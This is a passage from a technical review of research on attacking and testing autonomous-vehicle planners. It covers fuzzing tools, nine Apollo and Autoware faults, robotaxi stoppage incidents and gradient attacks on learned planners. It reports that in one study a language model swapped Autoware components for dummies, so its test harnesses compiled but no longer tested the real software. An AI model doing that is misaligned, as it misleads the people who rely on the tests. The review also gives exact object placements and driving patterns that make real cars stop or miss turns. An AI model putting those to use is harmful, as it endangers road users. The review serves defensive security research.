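PlanFuzz can find faults in a planner but cannot prove that there are none. According to Wan and colleagues, it may miss a fault because the search gets stuck on a candidate that no small change improves, or because it stops too early. They add that the fault may also require a road layout or traffic pattern that the recorded drives do not include.

The first problem affects genetic algorithms in general. They are based on the assumption that combining two promising tests will probably produce a better one, but Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that nothing guarantees this. They also tested eight open driving systems and found that most could pass a difficult test and then fail an easier one of the same kind. A search that always moves towards apparently harder tests could miss such a failure. This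 is not a concern in the blocked-lane example, because moving a box closer to the lane never increases the free width.

The second problem is that the recorded drives limited what PlanFuzz could test. Only 133 of the Apollo seeds come from the drive that followed the 2.7-metre lane. All the Autoware drives involved lane following, so PlanFuzz never tested how Autoware changes lane or crosses a junction. Both faults it found in Autoware therefore occur while following a lane.

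Wan and colleagues suggest that faults tied to unusual roads may matter less because they are harder to trigger. That is reasonable for accidental failures, but an attacker can choose the road. A tool could vary the road as well as the objects, but it would have to make sure the invariant still held on each new road.

PlanFuzz will neither search for nor report a way of stopping that the tester did not mark in the planner's code. Each test also covers only a single decision, so the tests may never reveal a fault that builds up over many decisions.

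### Using the code to choose the situations

Apollo sorts driving situations into 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or approaching a stop sign. In SafePlanner, Kim and colleagues studied Apollo's code and identified 80 possible transitions between scenes, including staying in the same one. They tested only 30, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked details that many of the others needed.

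They then combined the 30 transitions with the behaviour of one other vehicle, which could start in any of eight positions around the car and speed up, slow down, follow or change lane. They removed the combinations in which the vehicle moved away, which left 32 types of behaviour. This produced 712 starting scenarios, which a genetic algorithm expanded into the 20,635 tests.

SafePlanner's score combines the average distance between the two vehicles, the car's average distance from the lane centre and its average angle to the lane, without using the conditions in the code. These values describe awkward driving, but none of them shows how close the planner was to stopping. SafePlanner probably found the needless stops more because it covered a wide range of situations than because of its score.

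In a nine-hour comparison, purely random testing found four distinct faults and the full tool found about ten. The tool found about seven when either the scenario design or the genetic algorithm was removed. These results support using both parts, but the numbers are too small to show which matters more.

Kim and colleagues also found that their tests exercised 63 per cent of the decisions in the planner code they examined. The tests missed a stage in which Apollo can creep forward before crossing at right turns with traffic lights, because the simulated car was always moving too fast to enter it. Measuring coverage in the same way could show which parts of a planner PlanFuzz's recorded drives never reach.

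Coverage alone is a weak guide to what to test next. According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, the standards for white-box testing define coverage but do not describe how to generate test inputs. If a coverage report shows that the "blocked" branch never ran, the tester still has to discover that moving a box 20 centimetres would make it run.

SafePlanner runs the whole driving system in a simulator, so it can find faults that develop over several seconds, such as the imaginary wall that remained after a route change, but other components can also affect the result. In one collision, Apollo did not reliably detect a stationary vehicle until it was about 20 metres away. The car should have needed only about 6.5 metres to stop, but the path optimizer prevented full braking. The planner was still at fault, but separating its error from the late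 detection took detailed analysis. Kim and colleagues also had to sort their failures by hand, first into 156 groups and then by cause, whereas a PlanFuzz result already identifies the marked line of code that the planner reached.

Tests of a complete system can still focus on one component. *MoDitector* (2025) guides its search with a score for a chosen module. When it targeted the prediction module, it found an average of 75.3 failures of that module, compared with 33 without the module's score and 23.3 without any feedback.

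### Searching for hostile driving without the code

A search does not need the code when failure can be measured from outside. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, simulated four vehicles in a line on a motorway. The attacker drives the first, and the other three use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The attacker tries to make two of the followers collide while avoiding being hit. The gaps between the vehicles provide a continuous robustness score, which the search can use to measure progress towards a crash long before one happens.

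The group gave the attacker more freedom with each version. The first let the attacker choose only when and how hard to brake. The second, D4, added acceleration but required a fixed pattern. D4+ let the attacker choose a new throttle or brake setting every six seconds, with smooth changes in between. This revealed manoeuvres that the fixed patterns had excluded, in which the attacker opens a gap, lets the followers speed up, and then brakes.

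Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the next test. Bayesian optimization uses earlier tests to build a statistical model of the score, then uses the model to select a promising next test. The cross-entropy method draws tests from a probability distribution and gradually shifts it towards the better results. When the vehicles started from rest, Bayesian optimization found 1,594 successful attacks and cross-entropy found 369. At a steady speed, the figures were 1,840 and 869. Each setting allowed only 100 tests, which the researchers consider too few for cross-entropy, so a longer search might narrow the gap.

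D4+ covers sequences of speeding up and braking, which PlanFuzz could never discover because it makes every added vehicle travel at the tested car's speed. D4+ also requires the attacker to stay safe, a sensible condition for any threat model that includes an attacker's vehicle. However, adaptive cruise control is much simpler than a full planner, and repeated hard braking in heavy traffic would be hard to reconcile with Wan and colleagues' requirement that the attacker follow driving norms.

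Searches for collisions also need a rule for deciding who is at fault. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 crashes found by AV-Fuzzer, an earlier tool that changes how nearby vehicles drive. The other vehicles had caused 151 of them. PlanFuzz avoids most of this problem because its objects must meet the invariants' conditions.

### Language models and planner code

Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether language models could automate part of the search in Autoware. They analysed the code without running it and found 1,375 decision rules relevant to safety, 1,161 of them in planning. They then selected 740 places in the code, including 361 in planning, and asked two language models to write a test harness for each, which is a small program that sets up the code,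 feeds it test inputs and checks for crashes.

The models produced 2,960 harnesses, but only 652 ran tests. Of these, 37 crashed, and every crash was in code that a model had written to replace part of Autoware. When a harness did not compile, the researchers gave the model the error messages and asked for a repair. The stronger model often replaced the missing Autoware components with dummies, so the harness compiled but no longer tested the real software.

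Haque and colleagues confirmed no weaknesses in Autoware, but their result gives almost no indication of how many it has. Their study is also a limited test of language models, because both models they used were small enough to run on a single desktop graphics card. The stronger model's harnesses compiled at the first attempt 64 per cent of the time when it was given the surrounding source code and the results of the analysis, compared with 24 per cent without them.

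Their threat model would need changes to cover an attacker who controls only outside objects. It assumes the attacker sends false software messages, and it excludes physical changes to the surroundings. The harnesses also check for crashes and memory errors, so they would miss needless stops unless they included an invariant and placed objects accordingly. A tester could already use the list of decision rules to choose which lines of code to mark for PlanFuzz.

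Other tools apply language models before or after the search for a fault. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses them to create and edit traffic scenarios from plain-language requests, run planners on the results and adjust the planners' settings. At least 94 per cent of the edits were physically valid, compared with 31 per cent for an earlier tool. For an attack test, the edits would also have to meet the invariants' conditions. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) starts from a known failure in Apollo and traces it to a place in the source code, using records of the run and mismatches between the design and the implementation. This could reduce the manual sorting that SafePlanner required.

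PlanFuzz supplies only examples of a fault, so the tester must still work out when the fault occurs. Wan and colleagues suggest symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead to a given line. The derivation for the blocked lane did this by hand for a few lines of code, but symbolic execution scales poorly to a whole planner.

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) takes a less exact approach. A language model examines the record of a failure, describes its probable cause and proposes changes to the traffic, route or weather that should preserve that cause. Fixed rules convert the proposals into simulator files. The description of the cause matters because the type of failure alone is too little information to reproduce it. In one example, a model given only the fact that the original failure was a collision produced a scenario in which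 the car ran a red light.

This method raised the share of variations that clearly preserved the cause by 6.7 percentage points compared with asking a language model for variations directly, a difference that could be due to chance. With borderline cases included, the increase was 10.6 points, which was statistically significant. People still had to judge whether each new failure had the same cause as the original. For a fault found by PlanFuzz, a tester could automate much of that judgement by checking whether the new scenario takes the planner through the same branches to the same marked line.

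## Checking the faults on a complete vehicle and on real roads

Finding a fault in a planner's code with PlanFuzz does not show that a person could stop a moving car with a real box. Wan and colleagues reproduced three of the nine faults they found in a simulator with all the driving software running, and checked one of the three with a real car and real objects. Robotaxis have stopped in traffic many times, but the published reports seldom identify a planner fault as the cause.

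### The nine faults

Wan and colleagues count two failures as one fault if the same branches of the code cause both. The table uses their numbering. All the Apollo faults occur in both versions they tested.

| Fault | Situation | Software | Triggering object | Effect | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Following a lane | Apollo | Boxes just outside the lane | Permanent stop | Fixed 0.4 m buffer around static objects |
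| V2 | Changing lane | Apollo | Vehicle close behind in the car's own lane | Abandoned lane change, missed turn | 2.5 m threshold for occupying the target lane |
| V3 | Borrowing the oncoming lane | Apollo | Stationary vehicle or box in front of the blocking vehicle | Permanent stop | Code treats the two as a traffic queue |
| V4 | Borrowing the oncoming lane | Apollo | Box off the road | Permanent stop | Probable coding error in a visibility check |
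| V5 | Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian standing off the road near a crosswalk | Permanent stop | Large distance threshold around the car's path |
| V6 | Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian walking away from the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent | Crude test of walking direction |
| V7 | Junction with stop signs | Apollo | Two parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop | 5 m threshold for queuing in a lane |
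| V8 | Following a lane | Autoware | Boxes outside the lane | Permanent stop | 1.2 m buffer around static objects |
| V9 | Following a lane | Autoware | Two moving vehicles, one in each neighbouring lane | Emergency braking | 1.2 m buffer around predicted paths |

Eight of the faults come from cautious parameters or logic. The code does what its developers intended, but it uses too large a distance or infers too much from the position of a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle.

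V4 concerns a check Apollo makes before it borrows the oncoming lane, to see whether any obstacle hides too much of the view ahead. The code sweeps an imaginary 20-metre beam from the car's right to its left and records the angles at which the beam first touches an obstacle and then leaves it. If the two angles differ by more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), the code treats the view as blocked and the car stays where it is.

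The code fails to reset the variable that marks a right-hand edge as found when it moves on to a new obstacle. The sweep for the second obstacle starts with the beam pointing directly to the right, where it usually touches nothing. The code immediately takes this direction as the second obstacle's left-hand edge and calculates the blocked angle between it and the previous obstacle's right-hand edge. If that right-hand edge was 17 degrees to the right of straight ahead, the result is roughly 90 − 17 = 73 degrees, even if both obstacles are small boxes.

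Apollo's developers describe the check in a comment as applying to a single obstacle, which supports the view that this is a mistake rather than excess caution. Wan and colleagues describe the attack once with one box off the road and once with two. Both descriptions could be correct, because the vehicle blocking the lane may count as the first obstacle.

### What could remove a fault on a real vehicle

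PlanFuzz feeds the planner perfect object data. On a real road, the car's software has to detect, classify and track the object, and a mistake at any of these steps could keep the fault from being triggered.

The stop-sign code, for example, considers only objects labelled as bicycles or vehicles. If perception labels a parked bicycle as an unknown object, the code ignores it and the car drives on. The blocked lane in Apollo doesn't depend on labels in this way, but it does depend on accurate measurement. In a 2.7-metre lane with each box 10 centimetres outside its line, a combined error of little more than a centimetre would let the car through.

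The planner also has to keep making the same decision. PlanFuzz tests only single decisions, so it cannot show whether the planner does this. If a box caused one stop decision and the planner then chose to drive again, passengers might not notice.

Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on attacks against the AI components of driving systems. A detector may miss an object that is still too far away to affect braking, or the tracking software may compensate for a brief miss. They simulated a well-known attack on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector alone often contradicted those for the whole car.

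That experiment concerned perception, so it doesn't show how often planner faults disappear in a complete system. A planner's decision to stop should affect braking more reliably than a detector's error, because only local planning and control come between the decision and the brakes. It is less certain whether real objects produce the input that the fault requires.

An end-to-end test runs perception, planning and control together and lets the car's motion affect what it senses next. It can show whether real objects trigger a fault found in the planner. Testers still need the planner test to locate the fault, because a car that stops beside a bin may have mistaken the bin for a pedestrian, as Sun and colleagues found with TrashFuzz.

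### Two boxes beside an Autoware lane

Wan and colleagues sorted the faults they found into three groups (lane following, junctions and lane changes) and tested one from each group end to end. They ran the complete Apollo or Autoware software in LGSVL, the simulator that had also supplied their recorded drives. They repeated the simulations more than ten times but do not give a success rate.

The lane-following test used V8, the Autoware fault. Autoware draws several possible parallel paths and rejects any that passes too close to a static object within the next 35 metres. A path is too close if its centre is within 1.2 metres plus half the car's width of the object. If no path remains, the car stops.

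This rule gives the placements that trigger the fault. Suppose a lane is w metres wide and the inner side of each box is d metres outside its line. The gap between the boxes is then w + 2d. The middle path has the most room, so if Autoware rejects that one it rejects them all. The car stops when:

w + 2d ≤ car width + 2.4

Wan and colleagues report that the fault affects single-lane roads up to 4.35 metres wide. That corresponds to a car width of 1.95 metres when the boxes are on the lane lines (d = 0). For the same car width, each box can be up to about 82 centimetres from the line in a 2.7-metre lane, which agrees with their figure of more than 80 centimetres.

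In the simulation, the car began to slow as soon as it detected the boxes, and stopped about 10 metres before them. The researchers left the simulator running for about 30 minutes and the car did not move. That wait alone could not rule out a longer timeout, but they then read the code and confirmed that the car would never have moved while the boxes remained.

This is strong evidence that the fault still occurs when the planner runs with the rest of the software. Autoware's perception placed the boxes accurately enough, and the planner's decision stayed the same for the whole test. The wide buffer makes this more likely, because an error of 10 or 20 centimetres in a box's perceived position may not change the outcome.

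The three tests did not include V1, the similar fault in Apollo. Its margin is much narrower, so a success with Autoware is weak evidence that Apollo would also stop for real boxes. Anyone who cites the Apollo example as a practical attack is relying only on the code and the planner test.

### Parked bicycles at a stop sign

The junction test used V7. The researchers first drove Apollo through a junction with a stop sign on every road and no bicycles nearby, and the car stopped briefly and went on. When they added two parked bicycles at the roadside, the car reached the stop line and stayed there, although no other vehicle was at the junction.

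The two runs differed only in the bicycles, so the bicycles caused the stop. Apollo's perception must also have recognized them as bicycles, because the fault requires it. A simulated bicycle standing in the open is easier to recognize than a real one leaning on a railing or half hidden behind a bin, so the result may not hold on every real street.

The simulation did not test the strongest part of the claim, that the car would wait forever. This part is based on the code having no timeout, and an operator could add one or have a remote employee step in.

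### A follower who prevents a lane change

The third test used V2, in which the 2.5-metre threshold makes Apollo mistake a vehicle behind it for one in the target lane.

Suppose both lanes are w metres wide, and a follower 2.11 metres wide drives in the middle of the Apollo car's lane. The centre of the follower is w metres from the centre of the target lane, so its nearest side is at:

w − 2.11 / 2 = w − 1.055

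Apollo counts the follower as occupying the target lane if this is no more than 2.5 metres:

w − 1.055 ≤ 2.5
w ≤ 3.555

A follower who stays in the middle of the lane therefore blocks the lane change when lanes are up to about 3.55 metres wide. Wan and colleagues give 3.6 metres as the upper end for common lanes. At that width, the follower's nearest side is 2.545 metres away, so the follower has to drive about 5 centimetres off centre. That still leaves about 70 centimetres between the follower and the lane line, and nobody watching would think the driver was about to change lane.

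The simulation placed the car in the right-hand lane before a junction where it had to turn left. In one run, a vehicle followed it slightly to the right of the lane's centre, and Apollo changed lane normally. In the other, the follower drove slightly to the left of centre, and Apollo stayed in its lane and missed the turn. The follower was close behind in both runs, so its sideways position caused the failure, as expected from the 2.5-metre threshold.

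The required following distance is less certain. The paper's text gives a limit of 8 metres, but the simplified code gives 4 metres between the rear of the car and the front of the follower. The two figures may refer to different points on the vehicles. If both vehicles are 4.7 metres long, a 4-metre gap puts their centres 8.7 metres apart. The difference affects whether the follower obeys driving norms, since a car at 30 kilometres per hour covers 4 metres in less than half a second. A tester should measure the gap in the simulator before calling this an attack by an ordinary-looking driver.

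After missing the turn, the car would normally calculate a new route. Wan and colleagues point out that a persistent follower could disrupt each new route, so that in the worst case the passenger never arrives. They simulated one missed turn, which shows a delay, but did not test whether somebody could keep this up across a city, through traffic lights and other traffic.

### A drive between a box and a bin

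For the physical trial, Wan and colleagues marked a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park and used a cardboard box and a rubbish bin as obstacles. A person drove a Lincoln MKZ saloon with a roof LiDAR and satellite positioning equipment along the lane while it recorded sensor data. The researchers then ran Autoware's object detection, tracking and planning software on the recording.

In every frame of the recording, Autoware detected both objects and the planner decided to stop. Wan and colleagues conclude that the Autoware fault can occur in the real world.

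The trial supports part of that conclusion well. Real LiDAR data from a physical box and bin led the planner to the wrong decision, so the fault doesn't depend on the simulator's clean geometry. The trial is also more convincing because the lane was 3.5 metres wide, much wider than the 2.7 metres that the Apollo fault requires, and by the rule above each object could have stood about 42 centimetres outside its line. The driver also took the car along the lane, which is direct evidence that the way was open.

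However, the planner did not drive. The researchers kept a person at the wheel for safety, so the stop decisions never reached the brakes. The trial therefore left several things untested:

- how hard the car would have braked, and where it would have stopped
- whether the planner would have kept to its decision once the car was slowing down or standing still, with the objects at a constant distance
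- whether a human-driven car behind could have stopped in time
- whether camera data would have changed the result, because the detection software used only LiDAR

The simulation covers the first two points for a virtual car, and the recording covers real detection for a car that the planner did not control. Together they make a permanent stop on a real road likely, but neither demonstrates it. The account of the trial does not mention a second drive with the objects removed, so readers cannot rule out that Autoware would have stopped in that car park anyway. The code and the simulation make that unlikely, but the extra drive would have taken little effort.

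None of the seven Apollo faults was tested physically. On the course that the UC Irvine researchers set up, a person drove the car and the objects were a box and a bin. The bicycles were in the simulator. The press release is easy to misread on this point because it says the course was set up "to test the reactions of driverless cars" to roadside objects, and that boxes, bicycles, bins and traffic cones could make such a car halt abruptly (UC Irvine, 2022).

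### Robotaxis that stopped in service

Driverless cars in commercial service provide evidence from current software on real roads, but outsiders rarely learn why a car stopped. The table sorts the documented cases by how well they fit the threat model.

| Event | Knowledge of the code | Object | Planner at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car held up by traffic cones, reported in 2022 | No attacker | Cones that did not block the road | Suspected |
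| Human drivers "bullying" cautious cars, reported from 2016 to 2019 | Not needed | Moving vehicles | Possibly, but no fault identified |
| Cones on the bonnets of robotaxis, San Francisco, July 2023 | Not needed | On the car itself | Not shown |
| Power cut in San Francisco, December 2025 | No attacker | None | Cars waited for remote confirmation by design |
| Mass stoppage in Wuhan, March 2026 | No attacker known | None | Not known; police cited a system failure |
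| Two Waymo cars at a traffic light, reported in June 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Waymo car on tram tracks, San Diego, November 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The Waymo car at the cones is the closest match, although the planner is only a suspected cause and nobody placed the cones to stop the car.

Reports of people bullying self-driving cars also resemble the threat model. Wan and colleagues cite accounts from Waymo, Volvo and Uber of people exploiting the cars' caution. One Waymo car had trouble leaving stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of it. Those drivers only needed to know that the car would give way, not how its code worked. But if they took the car's turn at the junction, they broke the driving norms that the objects-only attacker must follow, and the car was right to let them pass.

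### Traffic cones as a protest

In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel began disabling robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This is the best-documented deliberate obstruction with an everyday object. According to Mission Local (2023), the group stopped a Waymo car and a Cruise car in the middle of one street within 45 minutes. KQED carried a reporter's eyewitness account of a car that switched on flashing orange lights and stayed still after two masked people put a cone on it.

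The protesters didn't need to know how the cars worked. In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), they told viewers that cones were everywhere and that "anyone can do it". Their attack therefore required less knowledge than Wan and colleagues assume an attacker has.

In another respect the protesters were stronger than an objects-only attacker, because they put the object on the car, which such an attacker may not touch. A cone on the bonnet can block a sensor's view or fall off into traffic, so a car that refuses to drive with one is probably behaving sensibly. Hope (2023) wrote in *Self-Driving Taxis Targeted by Activists in San Francisco* that the cones confused the sensors. If so, the failure began before the data reached the planner. No planning invariant would require the car to keep driving, and the protest is not evidence of any of the nine faults.

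The protest does help show who would want to stop these cars. Wan and colleagues suggested that a rival company might stop a competitor's cars to damage its reputation, or that attackers might have political or financial motives. The protesters' motive was political. They complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and acted shortly before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services, voted on expanding them.

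The protesters who used cones also accepted short stoppages. Mission Local reported that company staff could reach a disabled car in about ten minutes. Two boxes beside the road might delay a vulnerable car for longer, because staff would first have to work out what was wrong, and the boxes would still be there for the next car. But the boxes work only against a planner with the right fault on a narrow enough road. A protester with a cone can stop nearly any robotaxi, so the cone is the better choice for someone who only wants to stop cars and doesn't mind being seen. The planner faults would appeal more to an attacker who wants the stop to look accidental.

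### Mass stoppages without an attacker

The largest stoppages have been unrelated to roadside objects. Waymo cars were stranded on 20 December 2025 when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a public hearing on 9 January at which the company disclosed little about these cars. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the figures in a filing to the regulator.

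Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually continued by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops. Somebody retrieved the car after the rest, which number fewer than 64 and include cars parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding. From about 5 p.m., requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

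This partly resembles semantic denial of service, because the software kept running and a cautious rule stopped cars that could often have crossed safely. But the trigger was a failure of the city's power supply, not an object that a passer-by could leave at the kerb. The rule was reasonable for one dark junction, but it failed when hundreds of cars applied it on the same evening. A test of one planner on one recorded drive would not reveal that problem.

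Waymo points out that the count of 1,593 includes cars waiting in congestion or behind other stationary vehicles, so it is not a count of faults either. Waymo also says that one can't always tell whether a car needed help without reviewing the stop. A tester who uses a fixed time limit to detect needless stops faces the same difficulty.

On 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says police received the first reports at 8.57 p.m. According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Gioino (2026) reported that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours and that cars stalled on overpasses.

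Nothing in the reports supports a link between the Wuhan stoppage and the faults that PlanFuzz found, although Baidu also develops the public Apollo software. Roadside boxes could hardly have stopped about a hundred cars across a city in one evening. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a fallback rule that made the cars stop where they were. That explanation is plausible, but it is not an official finding, and the police announced only a "system failure".

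The Wuhan stoppages are better evidence about consequences. ifeng reports that several drivers ran into the back of stopped robotaxis. Wan and colleagues had warned of rear-end collisions but shown them only in simulation. Their warning applies whoever or whatever makes the car stop, because any car that stops in a live lane is dangerous.

### Stops with no published cause

Many smaller incidents are impossible to classify. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at a junction before calling the police. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car that got stuck at a level crossing on 17 November 2026 and reversed through the lowered barrier to get clear. LAist mentions an earlier case in which dozens of cars clogged a residential cul-de-sac.

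When an autonomous car fails to move off from a traffic light, the cause could in principle be a parked bicycle or a pedestrian at the kerb, but it could also be a failed sensor, a lost connection or an error in the map. The driver behind cannot tell which it was, and someone watching a video usually can't either, because the video doesn't show what the planner received.

Official data could help, but the public version has gaps. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, and two other city bodies objected when the state allowed Waymo to start commercial service without requiring it to report what they called a "large number of street interference incidents". The CPUC later acknowledged that it did not require details about cars that had stopped when they should have been moving. The CPUC (2024) announced on 7 November 2024 that operators would have to report these "stoppage events".

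Reports under the new rule cover 2025 onwards. According to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of every quarterly report up to the second quarter of 2026, and the public copies omit those parts. Waymo voluntarily released its figures for the power cut but said it still claimed confidentiality for fleet-wide stoppage data. The lack of documented attacks with roadside objects is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. An attack that looked like an ordinary delay might also be recorded in these reports as a stoppage.

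### Cars that were not cautious enough

The stoppages above fit Wan and colleagues' expectation that companies will err towards caution, but events in November 2026 show the industry also being too incautious.

Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the behaviour of Waymo's cars an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every market. Days later it recalled its robotaxis over how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, adds that one car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

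These incidents are consistent with the nine faults, since a planner can wait too long beside harmless cones on one street and drive into a closed lane on another. But they weaken the assumption that commercial planners consistently err towards caution. A developer who tests only for needless stops would miss the work-zone failures, and fixing those failures by widening every buffer around cones and barriers could create new versions of V1 and V8.

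## Applying the threat model to learned prediction and driving models

All nine faults that PlanFuzz found come from hand-written rules, such as a 0.4-metre buffer or a 5-metre threshold. Some of the best-known self-driving companies now leave driving decisions to neural networks. An attacker can still put objects in front of these cars without touching the cars, so the objects-only threat model still applies. But "knowing the implementation" means something different for a neural network, and testers have to search for faults in another way.

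### Learned planners in commercial cars

Tesla replaced its hand-written driving rules in stages during 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that the last stage came at the end of September and the change for city driving came much earlier that year. According to Teslarati, Tesla's head of AI says the company trains a single network as a whole, from sensor inputs to controls.

Waymo's cars also drive with a learned model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that proposes trajectories and a separate layer in the car that checks them. Waymo trains the model end to end, but it also outputs explicit objects and road elements that engineers can inspect. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* also discusses the British company Wayve, which trains one model for the whole driving task.

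This evidence comes largely from the companies and covers only American and British firms. Autoware still uses its rule-based planner by default, so a tester has to find out which kind of planner a particular car runs.

Waymo's checking layer may not prevent needless stops. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer compares each trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and steps in if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. A car that waits forever between two boxes doesn't hit anything or exceed a physical limit. Waymo's evaluation software examines how smoothly its cars make progress, so it could flag such a stop afterwards.

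### What an attacker can know about a network

For a programmed planner, white-box access means being able to read its branches and thresholds. For a learned planner, it can include:

- the architecture, which determines how the network's calculations fit together
- the weights
- the training data, which show what situations the network has rarely seen
- any hand-written code around the network, such as a layer that checks its trajectories

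An attacker who has the architecture and weights can run the network on any scene and see what it would do. An attacker who has the architecture and similar training data can train a substitute that may behave much like the original. The training data can also suggest where to look for faults. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that dangerous interactions make up less than 0.03 per cent of real driving time, so planners rarely learn from them.

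Even full access to a learned planner doesn't reveal a rule like Apollo's 5-metre threshold for bicycles, which one person could pass on to another. The two research planners that Seyam and colleagues tested, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, each contain about 90 million learned numbers. None of these represents a distance to a bicycle, so the attacker has to run the model to find a dangerous placement.

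This knowledge may also go out of date sooner, because retraining a network can change all its weights at once. By contrast, the Apollo faults remained from version 3.0 to 6.0 because nobody changed the relevant rules.

PlanFuzz writes boxes into the planner's object list. This would only partly test a model like Waymo's, which also receives learned features from the sensors. Those features can carry information that the object list leaves out, so a thorough test would have to put the boxes into simulated sensor data.

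### Searching with gradients

PlanFuzz needs its vulnerability distance because Apollo's decision stays the same until a box crosses a threshold. A network that outputs speeds or positions usually responds slightly to any small change in its input. Suppose a learned planner chooses 8 metres per second when a box is 50 centimetres outside the lane, and 7.9 when it is 40 centimetres outside. The car is still far from stopping, but the tester already knows which way to move the box.

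A tester who has the weights doesn't even need to try both positions. They can calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on a score of a small change in each input. Let x be the positions of the attacker's objects, and let L(x) be a score that falls as the car gets closer to failing. Let α be the step size and C the set of permitted positions. Each step of the search is:

x′ = x − α∇L(x)
new x = the point in C nearest to x′

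*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard method, called projected gradient descent. The second line serves the same purpose as PlanFuzz's rule for moving a misplaced box back to a permitted position. Like PlanFuzz's search, this one can get stuck where no small change improves the score.

Attacks on end-to-end models are harder to search for because these models take video as input. Seyam and colleagues needed about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor to render one scene for six cameras. They therefore copied the part of each planner that chooses the path and trained a small adapter to give it vehicle positions instead of images. They used this stand-in to search for ways one hostile car could cause a collision.

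Finding 50 scenes took about 30 processor-hours per planner, compared with an estimated 4,300 for a search that rendered every attempt. Most of the saving probably comes from avoiding rendering, since a search without gradients could use the same stand-in. In the rendered scenes, SparseDrive hit the hostile car in 32 of its 50 and DiffusionDrive in 26. Testers therefore need to confirm results from a stand-in by running the real model.

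The hostile car in these scenes does not have to follow the driving norms that Wan and colleagues require, and it can drive head-on at its target. But the researchers rejected every scene in which no path would stay at least 4 metres from the hostile car after a one-second reaction time. This removed 15 per cent of the attacks. Like a planning invariant, the check excludes situations that even a faultless planner could not handle.

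A gradient search can find a failure but can't trace it to a line of code. A network performs largely the same calculations whether the car drives or stops, so testers can't group failures by code branch as Wan and colleagues did, and must describe the fault less precisely. In a simulated crash test, Seyam and colleagues found that DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle before 95.9 per cent of collisions, which suggests a fault in planning rather than perception. They also sorted the attacks by type and found that DiffusionDrive failed mostly when another car cut in.

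Crash tests like this one can reward excess caution, so a team that measures only collisions could easily miss a planner that has learned to stop too often. In one comparison, training DiffusionDrive on scripted emergencies in which the correct answer was always to brake cut its collision rate from 37.5 to 33.1 per cent. Teaching it a suitable escape path for each scene cut the rate only a little further, to 30.8 per cent.

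### Misleading a prediction by driving

Even a planner with hand-written rules may depend on a neural network to predict where other vehicles will go. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, showed how an attacker could exploit this just by driving nearby. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who surveyed sensor attacks.)

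The prediction network uses a vehicle's recent positions to predict its movement over the next few seconds. The researchers took recorded drives and searched for small changes to one vehicle's recent path that would make the prediction as wrong as possible. They kept each position within 1 metre of the original. A car about 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre of space on each side, so it would stay in its lane. They also limited speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration to ranges based on the recorded traffic.

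The tests covered ten combinations of prediction model and dataset. With full access to the model, the attack raised the average error along the predicted path by 167 per cent and the error at the end of the path by 150 per cent. In 62.2 per cent of attacks, the prediction shifted by more than 1.85 metres, or half the width of a lane.

These figures describe a prediction at a single moment, but a car makes new predictions several times a second. On Apolloscape, a dataset of city driving, 53.6 per cent of single-moment attacks shifted the prediction by more than half a lane, but only 22 per cent did when the attack had to last three seconds. When the attacker had to stay within 20 centimetres of the original path, 27 per cent of single-moment attacks shifted the prediction that far.

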